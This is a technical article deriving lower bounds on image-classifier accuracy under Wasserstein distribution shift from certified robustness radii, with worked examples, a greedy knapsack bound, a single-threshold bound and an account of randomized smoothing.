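# From certified robustness radii to accuracy guarantees under distribution shift

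## Certified radii and Wasserstein shift

A classifier is a function that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, and they are usually judged by accuracy, the share of test inputs they label correctly. A classifier with high test accuracy can still be unreliable for two reasons. Changes to an image that a person would not notice can change the label it receives, and the images the classifier receives in use rarely come from quite the same source as the test set, because cameras, weather and seasons differ.

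Researchers in certified robustness prove that no change below a certain size can flip the label of a given input. Researchers in distributional robustness bound how low accuracy can fall if the data source drifts by a limited amount. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) work on the second problem in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* and call the first "orthogonal" to it. Still, proofs about single inputs carry some information about drift, since a drifting source amounts to many inputs, each changing a little or a lot. Using that information requires the certified radius from the first line of work and the Wasserstein distance from the second.

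### Radii and the certified accuracy curve

Let P be the data distribution, the source of labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label, and let f be the classifier. The distance to misclassification of an example is the size of the smallest change to x that makes f return something other than y:

$$m(x,y)=\inf\{\,\|x-x'\| : f(x')\neq y\,\}$$

The name comes from Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, who also call it the margin. An example that f already gets wrong has distance zero. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. A distance of 0.5 means something very different in each, so every figure has to come with its norm.

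For a neural network, the exact distance to misclassification m(x, y) is hard to compute because a misclassified input may lie in any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attack searches for a nearby misclassified input and gives an upper bound on this distance. For example, if it finds one at distance 0.8, then m(x, y) ≤ 0.8. A certified radius r(x, y) is a lower bound, with a proof that r(x, y) ≤ m(x, y). By convention, it is zero when f gets the example wrong or when the method can't prove anything. A small radius may therefore mean either that the input is fragile or that the proof is weak.

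Three families of methods produce most certified radii. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, returns the most frequent label, and converts that label's share of the votes into a radius. Bound propagation takes a region of altered inputs and over-estimates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could compute from them. It certifies the region if the correct label scores highest everywhere in the final over-estimate. Complete verifiers decide exactly whether any input within a given distance is misclassified, so repeated queries can narrow down the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

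The certified accuracy curve S(t) summarises the radii for a test set by giving the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least t. S(0) is 1 because every radius is at least zero. Just above zero, S(t) is the share of inputs with any proof, which cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and the curve never rises as t increases. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports points on this curve for a smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier labelled 57% of images correctly. It was correct with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 1.0 on 37% of images, and with a radius of at least 2.0 on 19%. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The figures come from 500 test images, and each certificate has a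 0.1% chance of error.

### The cost of moving a distribution

The curve S(t) describes the data as they stand. Describing a drift requires a distance between P and another distribution Q. Picture P as sand spread over the space of inputs and Q as a different arrangement of the same sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and its cost, in the simplest case, is the average distance that a grain travels. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the lowest cost of any plan that turns P into Q. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, suggest thinking of a limit on this distance as "a budget on the transportation cost". The distributions within distance ε of P are those that can be made by rearranging P at a cost of at most ε.

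Classification adds a complication, because each grain carries a label. The usual solution puts an infinite price on changing it. For two examples z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′), the cost of moving the first to the second is

$$c(z,z')=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y'\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the Wasserstein distance of order p, for any p from 1 upwards, is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

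Here Π(P, Q) is the set of all transport plans from P to Q, and the expectation averages over the probability mass being moved. A Wasserstein shift of size ε is a change from P to some Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. The norm in the transport cost has to be the one the verifier used for its radii, or the radii and the transport distances can't be compared directly.

The order p sets how heavily long movements count. Order 1 uses the average distance moved, and order 2 uses the root mean square. Order infinity, the limit as p grows, uses only the longest movement, excluding any with probability zero. Suppose half the data moves a distance of 2 and the other half stays put. The value of this plan is 1 at order 1, about 1.41 at order 2, and 2 at order infinity. Since the value of any plan never falls as p rises, a limit of ε is loosest at order 1 and tightest at order infinity.

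Other ways of comparing distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance, compare the probabilities that P and Q give to the same inputs. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* that if Q consists of inputs that P never produces, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite and the Hellinger distance is at its maximum of 1. These values are the same whether the photographs from Q are one shade darker than those from P or unrecognisable.

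### What fixed labels exclude

Because changing a label has infinite cost, any Q at a finite distance from P has exactly the same class proportions as P. Weber and colleagues use the term label shift for a change in how often each class occurs, including the arrival of new classes. Under the label-preserving cost, all such changes are infinitely far away, however mild. If a skin-lesion classifier is moved to a clinic where melanomas are twice as common, no Wasserstein guarantee of this kind applies, even if each individual picture looks just like the old ones. The Hellinger distance handles this case well, because the inputs are familiar and only their frequencies have changed. Wasserstein guarantees of this kind also exclude changes in the labelling rule. If a message that counted as legitimate last year counts as spam this year, moving inputs cannot describe the change.

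"Fixed labels" can mean two different things. Under the cost above, each input keeps its label when it moves, so a photograph of a cat remains an example of "cat" wherever it lands. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead fixes the probability of each label given the input and puts an order-1 Wasserstein limit on the shift in the inputs alone. Under that assumption, data that moves from the cat region into the dog region takes the label "dog", and class proportions can change at finite cost. Both set-ups are called covariate shift, though Kumar and colleagues use the term for the first. Neither assumption implies the other, so a guarantee proved under one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

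Having each example keep its original label when it moves is harmless if the movements are small. But if a movement is long enough to turn a cat into a dog, the example still counts as a cat, and a classifier that sensibly answers "dog" is marked wrong. Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that under this convention even the best possible classifier can have a positive error rate. With two classes and a limit of ε on each movement, the error can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. A classifier with a very large certified radius is also marked correct for still answering "cat" after the picture has become a dog, so a large radius is not desirable in that case.

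### A budget for each input and a budget on average

Most work on certified robustness assumes an adversary that may change each input by up to ε. Accuracy against that adversary is at least S(ε), which follows directly from the definitions. A Wasserstein shift of order 1 limits only the average movement, so the accuracy guarantee cannot be read off the curve S in the same way.

Suppose three inputs are equally likely and have certified radii of 1.2, 1.5 and 6, each equal to the true distance to misclassification. With ε = 1, every radius exceeds ε, so S(1) is 100%.

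| Input | Distance to misclassification | Movement with at most 1 per input | Movement with at most 1 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | up to 1, still correct | 1.2, now wrong |
| B | 1.5 | up to 1, still correct | 1.5, now wrong |
| C | 6 | up to 1, still correct | 0, still correct |

The adversary in the last column leaves C alone, because fooling the classifier there would take too much movement, and uses C's share of the allowed movement to move both A and B further than ε. The average movement is (1.2 + 1.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.9, which is within the limit, and accuracy drops from 100% to 33%. Because a distribution can split its mass, the adversary can use the remaining movement to shift a twentieth of C's probability, which lowers accuracy to 31.7%.

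The three-input distribution is not an especially bad case. If every input had a radius of 1.01, S(1) would still be 100%, but an adversary with an average budget of 1 could push 99% of the probability across the boundary, leaving an accuracy of 1%. So S(ε) alone gives no useful lower bound on accuracy under an order-1 shift of size ε. C's radius of 6 gives the three-input distribution what protection it has, but S(1) would be the same if that radius were 1.01. Any sound guarantee has to use the curve beyond ε, as the greedy bound does by applying the budget to the smallest radii first.

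At higher orders, the same adversary causes fewer errors with the same ε. At order 2, the squared movements may add up to 3. Moving all of A uses 1.44 of that, and the remaining 1.56 is enough to move about 69% of B, since moving all of B would take 2.25. Accuracy is then about 44%. At order infinity, nothing may move by more than 1, so every input stays correct and accuracy is 100%, which equals S(1).

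That last agreement holds in general. As Pydi and Jog explain, a shift has size at most ε at order infinity exactly when some transport plan moves no part of the probability further than ε, which amounts to letting each input change by up to ε. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the worst case under such shifts equals the worst case under such per-input changes for any loss that takes finitely many values, including plain right-or-wrong accuracy. So at order infinity, certified accuracy at ε is already the bound on accuracy under shift. Some certificates, including those of Cohen and colleagues, cover only changes strictly smaller than the radius, and for these the safe figure is the share of inputs whose radius is strictly above ε.

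The gap between the two kinds of budget also shows up in measurements. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, attacked networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to withstand small changes, on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for each image, average accuracy under a standard battery of attacks was 57.66%. With the same 8/255 as an order-2 budget, their best attack lowered it to 45.46%. The result depended on the loss that the attack tried to increase. A standard loss, which also rewards making wrong answers worse, left accuracy at 79.00%. This made the networks look more robust than under the weaker adversary, but the attack was using budget on images they already got wrong. The expected drop appeared only when Bai and colleagues switched to a loss that is flat on those images. An average budget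 thus gives the adversary a further advantage that the three-input example lacks, since it can leave inputs the model already gets wrong unchanged and use their allowance elsewhere.

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports results for five networks, again at 8/255. One network was right on 84.92% of unaltered images, 57.05% under a per-image attack and 42.99% under the order-2 attack. For all five, accuracy was 14 to 18 points lower under the order-2 attack than under the per-image attack. Attacks give only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, so the true worst-case figures may be lower in both cases, and these experiments certify nothing. An order-1 budget of the same size would allow every shift that the order-2 budget allows, and more.

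The right budget for a real drift depends on its cause. Fog can be thick in some photographs and absent from others, and Kumar and colleagues cite changes in lighting and weather as a reason not to assume one fixed limit for every image. A limit on the average change fits such cases better. It also allows stranger shifts, since at order 1 a very small share of the inputs may move very far if the rest hardly move.

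## Turning a list of radii into a bound on accuracy

In the three-input example, the adversary skipped the input with the largest certified radius and used its allowance on the other two. Bounding accuracy under an order-1 shift means finding the largest share of the data that any shift within the limit ε can cause the model to misclassify, given the list of certified radii.

As an example, ten equally likely inputs have certified radii 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the shift has size ε = 0.05. The input with radius 0 counts as wrong. The other nine have radii above 0.05, so accuracy is at least 90% if no input may move further than 0.05. If the limit applies only to the average movement, accuracy is at least 63.3%.

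### The least movement a failure requires

Let Q be any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of P, and take a transport plan that turns P into Q by moving examples an average distance of at most ε. The plan may split an example and send its parts to different places. Let v(x, y) be the fraction of (x, y) that ends up at inputs f gets wrong. Since the plan turns P into Q, the failure rate of f under Q is E[v], the average of v over P.

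A part of an example that fails must have travelled some minimum distance. The plan cannot change labels at finite cost, so a failing part of (x, y) sits at some x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. The distance from x to x′ is then at least the distance to misclassification m(x, y), which is at least the certified radius r(x, y). The parts that do not fail add nothing negative to the cost. Averaging the p-th powers of the movements therefore gives

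$$\mathbb{E}[\,v\,r^p\,]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|x-x'\|^p\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^p$$

The Wasserstein distance is an infimum over plans, and perhaps no plan attains it. In that case, for any η > 0, we can use a plan with cost at most ε + η. This gives the same inequality with ε + η in place of ε, and letting η go to zero gives the same final bound. The argument also covers certificates that exclude only changes strictly smaller than the radius, because a failure still requires a movement of at least r.

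Nothing else about Q entered the argument, so every Q within the limit obeys the same inequality. Its failure rate cannot exceed the solution of

$$\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}[v]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,v\,r^p\,]\le\varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v\le 1$$

### Smallest radii first

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone maximises the total value of items in a bag that holds a limited weight, and can include a fraction of an item. The best strategy is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Here an example's value is its probability and its weight is that probability times r^p, so its value per unit of weight is 1/r^p. The adversary should therefore start with the smallest radius and work upwards until the budget runs out.

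In the ten-input example at order 1, each input has probability 0.1, so moving all of an input's probability a distance equal to its radius r uses 0.1 × r of the 0.05 budget.

| Certified radius | Budget needed to move the whole input | Part moved | Budget left | Failure rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | all | 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | all | 0.02 | 30% |
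| 0.3 | 0.03 | two thirds | 0 | 36.7% |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.04 to 0.12 each | none | 0 | 36.7% |

No shift of size 0.05 can make more than 36.7% of the data fail, so accuracy stays at or above 63.3%, which is the greedy bound. The greedy calculation does not use the six inputs with radii of 0.4 or more, so their radii could all be ten times larger without changing the result.

The table shows only that the greedy allocation is possible. To prove that no other allocation does better, take any number λ ≥ 0 and any v that satisfies the constraints. The quantity ε^p − E[v r^p] is not negative, so adding λ times that quantity to E[v] cannot lower it:

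$$\mathbb{E}[v]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[v]+\lambda\big(\varepsilon^p-\mathbb{E}[v r^p]\big)\;=\;\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\big[v\,(1-\lambda r^p)\big]\;\le\;\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda r^p)\big]$$

The last step holds because v lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side no longer contains v, so every choice of λ gives a valid bound on failure, and the best such bound is

$$\text{failure}\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda r^p)\big]\Big\}$$

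This minimisation is the dual of the knapsack problem, and its minimum is the greedy value. Let R be the radius at which the greedy allocation runs out of budget, and set λ = 1/R^p. The allocation has v = 1 for r < R, where 1 − λr^p is positive, and v = 0 for r > R, where it is negative. At r = R the term is zero, so the fraction moved there does not matter. Because the greedy allocation also uses the whole budget, both inequalities in the chain become equalities, and the greedy failure rate equals the upper bound for all allocations. If the budget is large enough to move everything, the bound on failure is 1 and the guarantee is empty.

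In the example, R is 0.3, so λε is 0.05/0.3, or 16.7%. The inputs with radii 0, 0.1 and 0.2 contribute 1, 2/3 and 1/3, each times a probability of 0.1, for a total of 20%. The two terms again add up to 36.7%. A different λ would give a weaker bound, but still a valid one.

### The exact theorem for true distances

The greedy allocation is more than a device for proving a bound. If the radii equal the true distances to misclassification, a real shift carries it out. Chen and colleagues restate this result from Blanchet and Murthy and from Gao and Kleywegt, two pairs of operations researchers who had solved the general problem. Their setting has N equally likely data points, an open set of safe outcomes and a norm. Sort the points by their distance d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N to the unsafe set, and let j be the largest number of points whose distances add up to at most Nε. If j is smaller than N, the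 highest probability of an unsafe outcome over all distributions within order-1 distance ε is exactly

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(j+\frac{N\varepsilon-\sum_{i=1}^{j}d_i}{d_{j+1}}\Big)$$

and if j equals N, it is 1. The theorem also describes a distribution that reaches this value. Points that are already unsafe stay where they are, the next-closest points go to their nearest unsafe location, one point is split, and the rest do not move. With the ten radii as true distances, Nε is 0.5, j is 3 (the distances 0, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3), and the remaining 0.2 is enough for two thirds of the fourth point.

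Whether an input is safe depends on its label, so a classifier has no single safe set. Ho-Nguyen and Wright therefore treat the input and label as one data point, under the label-preserving cost. They use Blanchet and Murthy's duality theorem to show that the worst-case error equals the dual expression above at order 1, with the true distance m in place of r. This holds for any distribution P, including a continuous one. When P consists of finitely many points, they derive the knapsack problem and solve it by the same greedy rule.

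Their cost function does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so it can be the p-th power of a norm, and the same theorem with budget ε^p covers every finite order p. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write out the order-p allocation for classifiers with fixed labels.

### Replacing true distances with certified radii

The theorem for true distances does not apply directly to certified radii, but the bound derived here from the radii is still sound. Since r ≤ m, any allocation that is feasible in the knapsack problem at the true distances is also feasible at the radii. Using the radii therefore cannot lower the knapsack maximum, so the resulting accuracy guarantee is never higher than the one the true distances would give.

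Suppose that the input with certified radius 0.1 is actually 0.4 from its nearest misclassified neighbour, and that all the other radii are exact. The true distances are then 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and so on. A budget of 0.5 is just enough to move the inputs at 0.2 and 0.3, so the true worst-case accuracy is 70%. The guarantee of 63.3% is still correct, but it is nearly seven points too low. Weak proofs lower the guarantee most on inputs with small certified radii, because the greedy allocation takes those inputs first. A weak proof on the input with radius 1.2 would not change the guarantee as long as the certified radius stayed above 0.3.

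The list of radii alone can't support a stronger guarantee. Every radius on it could equal the true distance, in which case some shift would lower accuracy to the greedy value. A stronger guarantee needs larger certified radii or more knowledge about the classifier.

Attack distances are upper bounds on the true distances, so an allocation based on them gives a level that accuracy can fall to, but the true worst case may be lower. For each test image, Le and colleagues searched for misclassified inputs nearby, then solved a linear programme to decide how much probability to send to each. They tested one network on each of three image collections, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The lowest accuracies they reached across several search methods were as follows.

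| Test images | ε | No shift | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Even a perfect verifier could not certify accuracy above these figures for these networks on the same images. At order 1 and these values of ε, almost no accuracy is left to certify.

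Choosing the allocation well accounts for part of the drop. The order-2 attack by Bai and colleagues moves each image entirely to a single altered version, and it left the CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 46.71%. Le and colleagues took candidates from the same attack, run at ε and at 4ε, pulled them closer to the original images by bisection, and optimised the amounts moved, which lowered accuracy to 31.42%. Their own search for nearby errors lowered it further, to the 25.19% in the table.

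### How much shift a given accuracy can survive

The same calculation can run in reverse, from a tolerable failure rate ρ to the size of shift needed to exceed it. The smallest shift that makes a share ρ of the data fail moves the share with the smallest distances. At order 1, the size of this shift is the sum of those distances, each weighted by its probability. Chen and colleagues prove that the failure rate stays at or below ρ for every shift of size ε exactly when this size is at least ε.

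In the ten-input example, making half the data fail requires a shift of size at least (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/10 = 0.10. Accuracy therefore stays at 50% or above under any shift of size up to 0.10, twice the size considered so far.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the condition in terms of conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. For ρ = 50%, the worst outcomes are the five smallest distances, their average is 0.2, and ρ times that average is again 0.10. They extend the equivalence to arbitrary distributions, where there is no list of individual points to sort. The equivalence fails at ε = 0, as Chen and colleagues point out. With ρ = 5%, ρ times the average is zero in the example because one input in ten is already wrong, so the condition that this product is at least ε holds at ε = 0 even though the failure rate is 10%.

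### Reading the bound off the certified accuracy curve

Papers on certified robustness usually publish the certified accuracy curve S(t) rather than a list of radii. The curve contains everything the bound needs. Put λ = 1/R into the order-1 dual and subtract from 1 to turn failure into accuracy:

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{R}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{r}{R}\Big)\Big]\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(r,R)]-\varepsilon}{R}$$

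The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities. The chance that min(r, R) is at least t is S(t) for t up to R and zero beyond that, so E[min(r, R)] is the area under S between 0 and R. Every R gives a valid bound, and the best one is

$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;\sup_{R>0}\;\frac{1}{R}\Big(\int_0^R S(t)\,dt-\varepsilon\Big)$$

For the ten inputs, S is 90% up to 0.1, 80% from 0.1 to 0.2, 70% from 0.2 to 0.3 and 60% from 0.3 to 0.4. The area under S up to R = 0.3 is 0.24, so the formula gives (0.24 − 0.05)/0.3 = 63.3%. It gives 60% at R = 0.2 and 62.5% at R = 0.4.

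The bound can also be found graphically. A horizontal line lowered from the top of the graph of S cuts off a region on the left, below the curve and above the line. When the area of that region reaches ε, the line's height is the guaranteed accuracy. In the example, the line stops at 63.3%. The three steps above it are each 0.1 wide and stand 26.7, 16.7 and 6.7 points above the line, so their total area is 0.05. The line's final height depends on how quickly the curve falls just to the right of zero.

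Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, published a counterpart of this formula in a different field. They study decisions that have to satisfy a safety requirement with high probability, such as a portfolio that must reach a minimum return, when the probability distribution itself is uncertain. Let g(t) be the probability that the outcome lies at least t away from violating the requirement. They prove that the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − ρ under every order-1 shift of size ε exactly when

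$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\max_{y\ge 0}\int_0^y\big(g(t)-(1-\rho)\big)\,dt$$

This is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1 − ρ, and solving the inequality for 1 − ρ gives the formula above with g in place of S. Their proof assumes a reference distribution from a smooth family that includes the Gaussian, under which no single distance has positive probability. A finite test set violates this assumption because each of its radii has positive probability, but the derivation through the dual does not require the assumption.

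If a paper reports S at only a few radii, we can use the value at the next reported radius for all the radii in between. Because S never rises, this cannot increase the area, so the bound still holds. Some papers report only the average certified radius. If no radius exceeds R, the area up to R equals that average, so accuracy is at least (average − ε)/R. For the ten inputs, the average is 0.51 and the largest radius is 1.2, which gives (0.51 − 0.05)/1.2, or 38.3%. The average is a poor summary for this purpose because the large radii that raise it add little protection.

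### Higher orders

At order p the area under S gets a weight that grows with t:

$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;\sup_{R>0}\;\frac{1}{R^p}\Big(\int_0^R p\,t^{p-1}S(t)\,dt-\varepsilon^p\Big)$$

The greedy calculation is easier to do by hand. At order 2 with ε = 0.05, the squared movements of the ten inputs may add up to 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025. The input with radius 0 needs no movement, and the one with radius 0.1 uses 0.01 of this total. The remaining 0.015 is enough to move 37.5% of the input with radius 0.2, which needs 0.04 in full. The failure rate is therefore 2.375/10 = 23.75%, and the guaranteed accuracy is 76.25%.

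At order infinity the guarantee is the ordinary certified accuracy at radius 0.05, which is 90%.

### The single-threshold bound

A simpler argument needs only one point on the curve. Choose a threshold R and give up on every input whose certified radius is below it. An input with a radius of at least R can fail only by moving at least R. Markov's inequality limits how often that can happen: if the average of a non-negative quantity is at most a, the quantity reaches a level b with probability at most a/b. With the p-th power of the movement as the quantity, ε^p as the limit on its average and R^p as the level, the result is

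$$\text{failure under }Q\;\le\;\Pr(r<R)+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\Big)^p$$

Accuracy is then at least S(R) − (ε/R)^p. In the example at order 1, this bound is 40% at R = 0.1, 55% at R = 0.2, 53.3% at R = 0.3 and 47.5% at R = 0.4. It is weaker at small R because the Markov term (ε/R)^p is large, and at large R because too few inputs count toward S(R). The best value, 55%, is about eight points below the greedy bound.

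The loss has an exact expression. Setting λ = 1/R^p in the dual gives the same two terms minus a third:

$$\Pr(r<R)+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\Big)^p-\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{r}{R}\Big)^p\,\mathbf{1}\{r<R\}\Big]$$

where the symbol **1**{r < R} equals 1 for inputs with a radius below R and 0 for the others. The subtracted term is the amount by which the single-threshold bound is weaker at the same R. It arises because the simpler argument lets every input below the threshold fail for free, while the knapsack charges for moving it. The two bounds agree only when every radius below R is zero.

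At R = 0.2 in the example, the only positive small radius is 0.1, and the loss is 0.1 × 0.1/0.2, or 5 points. At R = 0.3 the loss is 10 points. The best single-threshold bound uses R = 0.2 and the best greedy bound uses R = 0.3. The gap between these two bounds is 8.3 points, which is between the two losses. The gap is always at least the loss at the best single threshold and at most the loss at the greedy cut-off.

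| Order | Greedy bound | Best single-threshold bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 55% |
| 2 | 76.25% | 73.75% |
| Infinity | 90% | 90% |

At order infinity the two coincide, since the Markov term vanishes for any R above ε.

Sorting the full list of radii takes almost no compute, so someone who has the list has no reason to accept the weaker single-threshold bound. That bound is useful when only one point of the curve is known. For example, the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was correct with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 1.0 on 37% of images. Under an order-1 shift of size 0.1 in the same norm, its accuracy is therefore at least 37% − 10% = 27%, before any allowance for sampling error.

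### The single threshold in published work

In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) use the single-threshold bound to extend a guarantee about one distribution to nearby distributions. They study models fitted by optimisation, such as a band around a regression line that should contain new observations. A model's risk is the probability that it handles a new observation wrongly. Its adversarial risk at radius R, which corresponds to Pr(r < R), is the probability that it would handle some point within R of a new observation wrongly. The paper proves that if the order-1 distance between the old and new distributions is at most μ, the risk under the new one is at most the adversarial risk under the old one plus μ/R. The proof is the Markov argument, which the paper credits to earlier work.

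Their own contribution is to estimate the adversarial risk from the training data alone, with no verifier and no test set. They count the training points that have a failure within distance R or that the fitted model only just accommodates, and they call this count the adversarial complexity. A formula then converts the count into an upper bound on the adversarial risk that holds with a chosen confidence. The user may try several values of R and keep the best result, but must divide the permitted chance of error among the values tried. This loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of that chance. The guarantee also covers every distribution within distance μ at once, so it still holds if someone designs the shift after seeing the fitted model.

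A geometric example illustrates the result. The model is the convex hull of 500 points drawn at random from a disk of radius 1, which is the smallest convex region containing all the points. A new point counts as a failure if it falls outside the hull. With μ = 0.001, the best of the 30 values of R tried was 0.023, which gave a risk of at most 0.2088 with 99.9% confidence.

They then computed the actual risk under two shifts that use the whole budget. The first emptied a ring at the edge of the disk and moved its mass to the boundary. This gave a risk of 0.0719, but much of that mass was already outside the hull, so moving it did not raise the risk. The second moved only the mass just inside the hull's edge to just outside it, which gave a risk of 0.1178. It is nearly the greedy shift, except that the mass moves along the radius of the disk, which is not necessarily the shortest route out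 of the hull. The bound is 1.8 times the risk under this second shift.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap comes from the single threshold. The disk has circumference 2π and area π, so the probability mass within a small distance t of the hull's edge is about 2t. Moving all the mass within distance T of the edge uses about T² of the transport budget, so a budget of 0.001 reaches T ≈ 0.032 and adds about 0.063 to the risk. The hull must then have missed about 0.055 of the disk before any shift. The single-threshold bound for a known distribution would therefore be 0.055 + 2R + 0.001/R, which is lowest, at about 0.144, when R ≈ 0.022. This is close to the 0.023 that Campi and colleagues found by trial. The single threshold thus accounts for roughly 0.026 of the excess over 0.1178. The larger part, about 0.065, comes from making a statement with 99.9% confidence about an unknown distribution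 from 500 points.

A second run with 2,000 points, a budget of 0.0001 and 99.99% confidence gave a bound of 0.0662. The computed risks were 0.0259 for the ring and 0.0374 for the shift near the hull's edge, so the bound is again about 1.8 times the larger risk.

Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the same bound to control engineering in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*. A reachable set is the region that the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, can occupy at a given moment. They estimate one such set for each time step from sampled trajectories, and count a new trajectory as a failure if it falls outside the corresponding set at any step. They prove that the failure probability after a shift of size μ is at most the adversarial risk bound plus μ/R. The proof applies the theorem of Campi and colleagues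 to whole trajectories, so μ measures how far complete trajectories move.

In a simulation, they fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories of a two-dimensional system over 25 time steps, and repeated the experiment five times. They then tested the sets on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different source, where the average starting point moved by 0.01 in each coordinate, the spread of starting points grew by 5%, and the random disturbances changed by a similarly small amount. They put the order-1 distance at no more than 0.0243. The observed failure rate stayed below the theoretical bound for all three set shapes they tried, which were balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (polytopes built from a fixed list of directions).

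The observed rates satisfy the bound in these cases but do not show that it is tight. When the distance μ is 0.0243, μ/R alone exceeds 5% unless R is greater than about 0.49, and a larger R raises the other term. Pantazis and Chong warn that μ/R can grow a great deal for a markedly different distribution unless the user retunes R.

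## How verifiers produce radii, and in what form

The greedy bound needs one certified radius per test input. Randomized smoothing produces these radii directly. Bound propagation and complete verifiers usually check only whether any change up to one chosen size can flip the label, so the user has to assemble the radii from the results.

### Radii from noisy votes

Randomized smoothing can turn any base classifier f into a majority-vote classifier g. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, independent for every pixel, with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that f returns the correct label on a noisy copy of x. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is above 1/2, g still returns the correct label after any change with an ℓ2 norm below

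$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 gives a radius of 0.42, and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof considers the worst base classifier f consistent with p. A change δ to the input moves the centre of the noise, which lowers the probability of the correct label most when all of f's errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that f, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Since f could be this classifier, no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

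Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. From the count they compute a lower confidence limit on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and use it in place of p in the formula. If 80,000 of the fresh copies get the guessed label, the limit is about 0.796 and the radius drops from 0.42 to 0.41. If the limit is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. The greedy bound counts both abstentions and wrong guesses as a radius of zero.

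The number of copies also limits how large a radius can be. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit on p is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error, so no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this maximum is about 3.81σ, and ten times as many copies raise it only to about 4.35σ. The maximum affects the greedy bound only if the budget is large enough to reach inputs whose radii equal it.

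The ImageNet summary table from Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for the classifier with σ = 0.5, which is above that classifier's ceiling of 1.91. The 19% probably belongs to the classifier with σ = 1, which has an ordinary accuracy of 44%, not the 57% printed in the table. The table also picks the best noise level separately for each radius. Each noise level defines a different classifier, so the rows of such a table don't form a single curve that the greedy bound can use.

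Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or about 42 hours for the 10,000 test images. Certifying one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network took 110 seconds.

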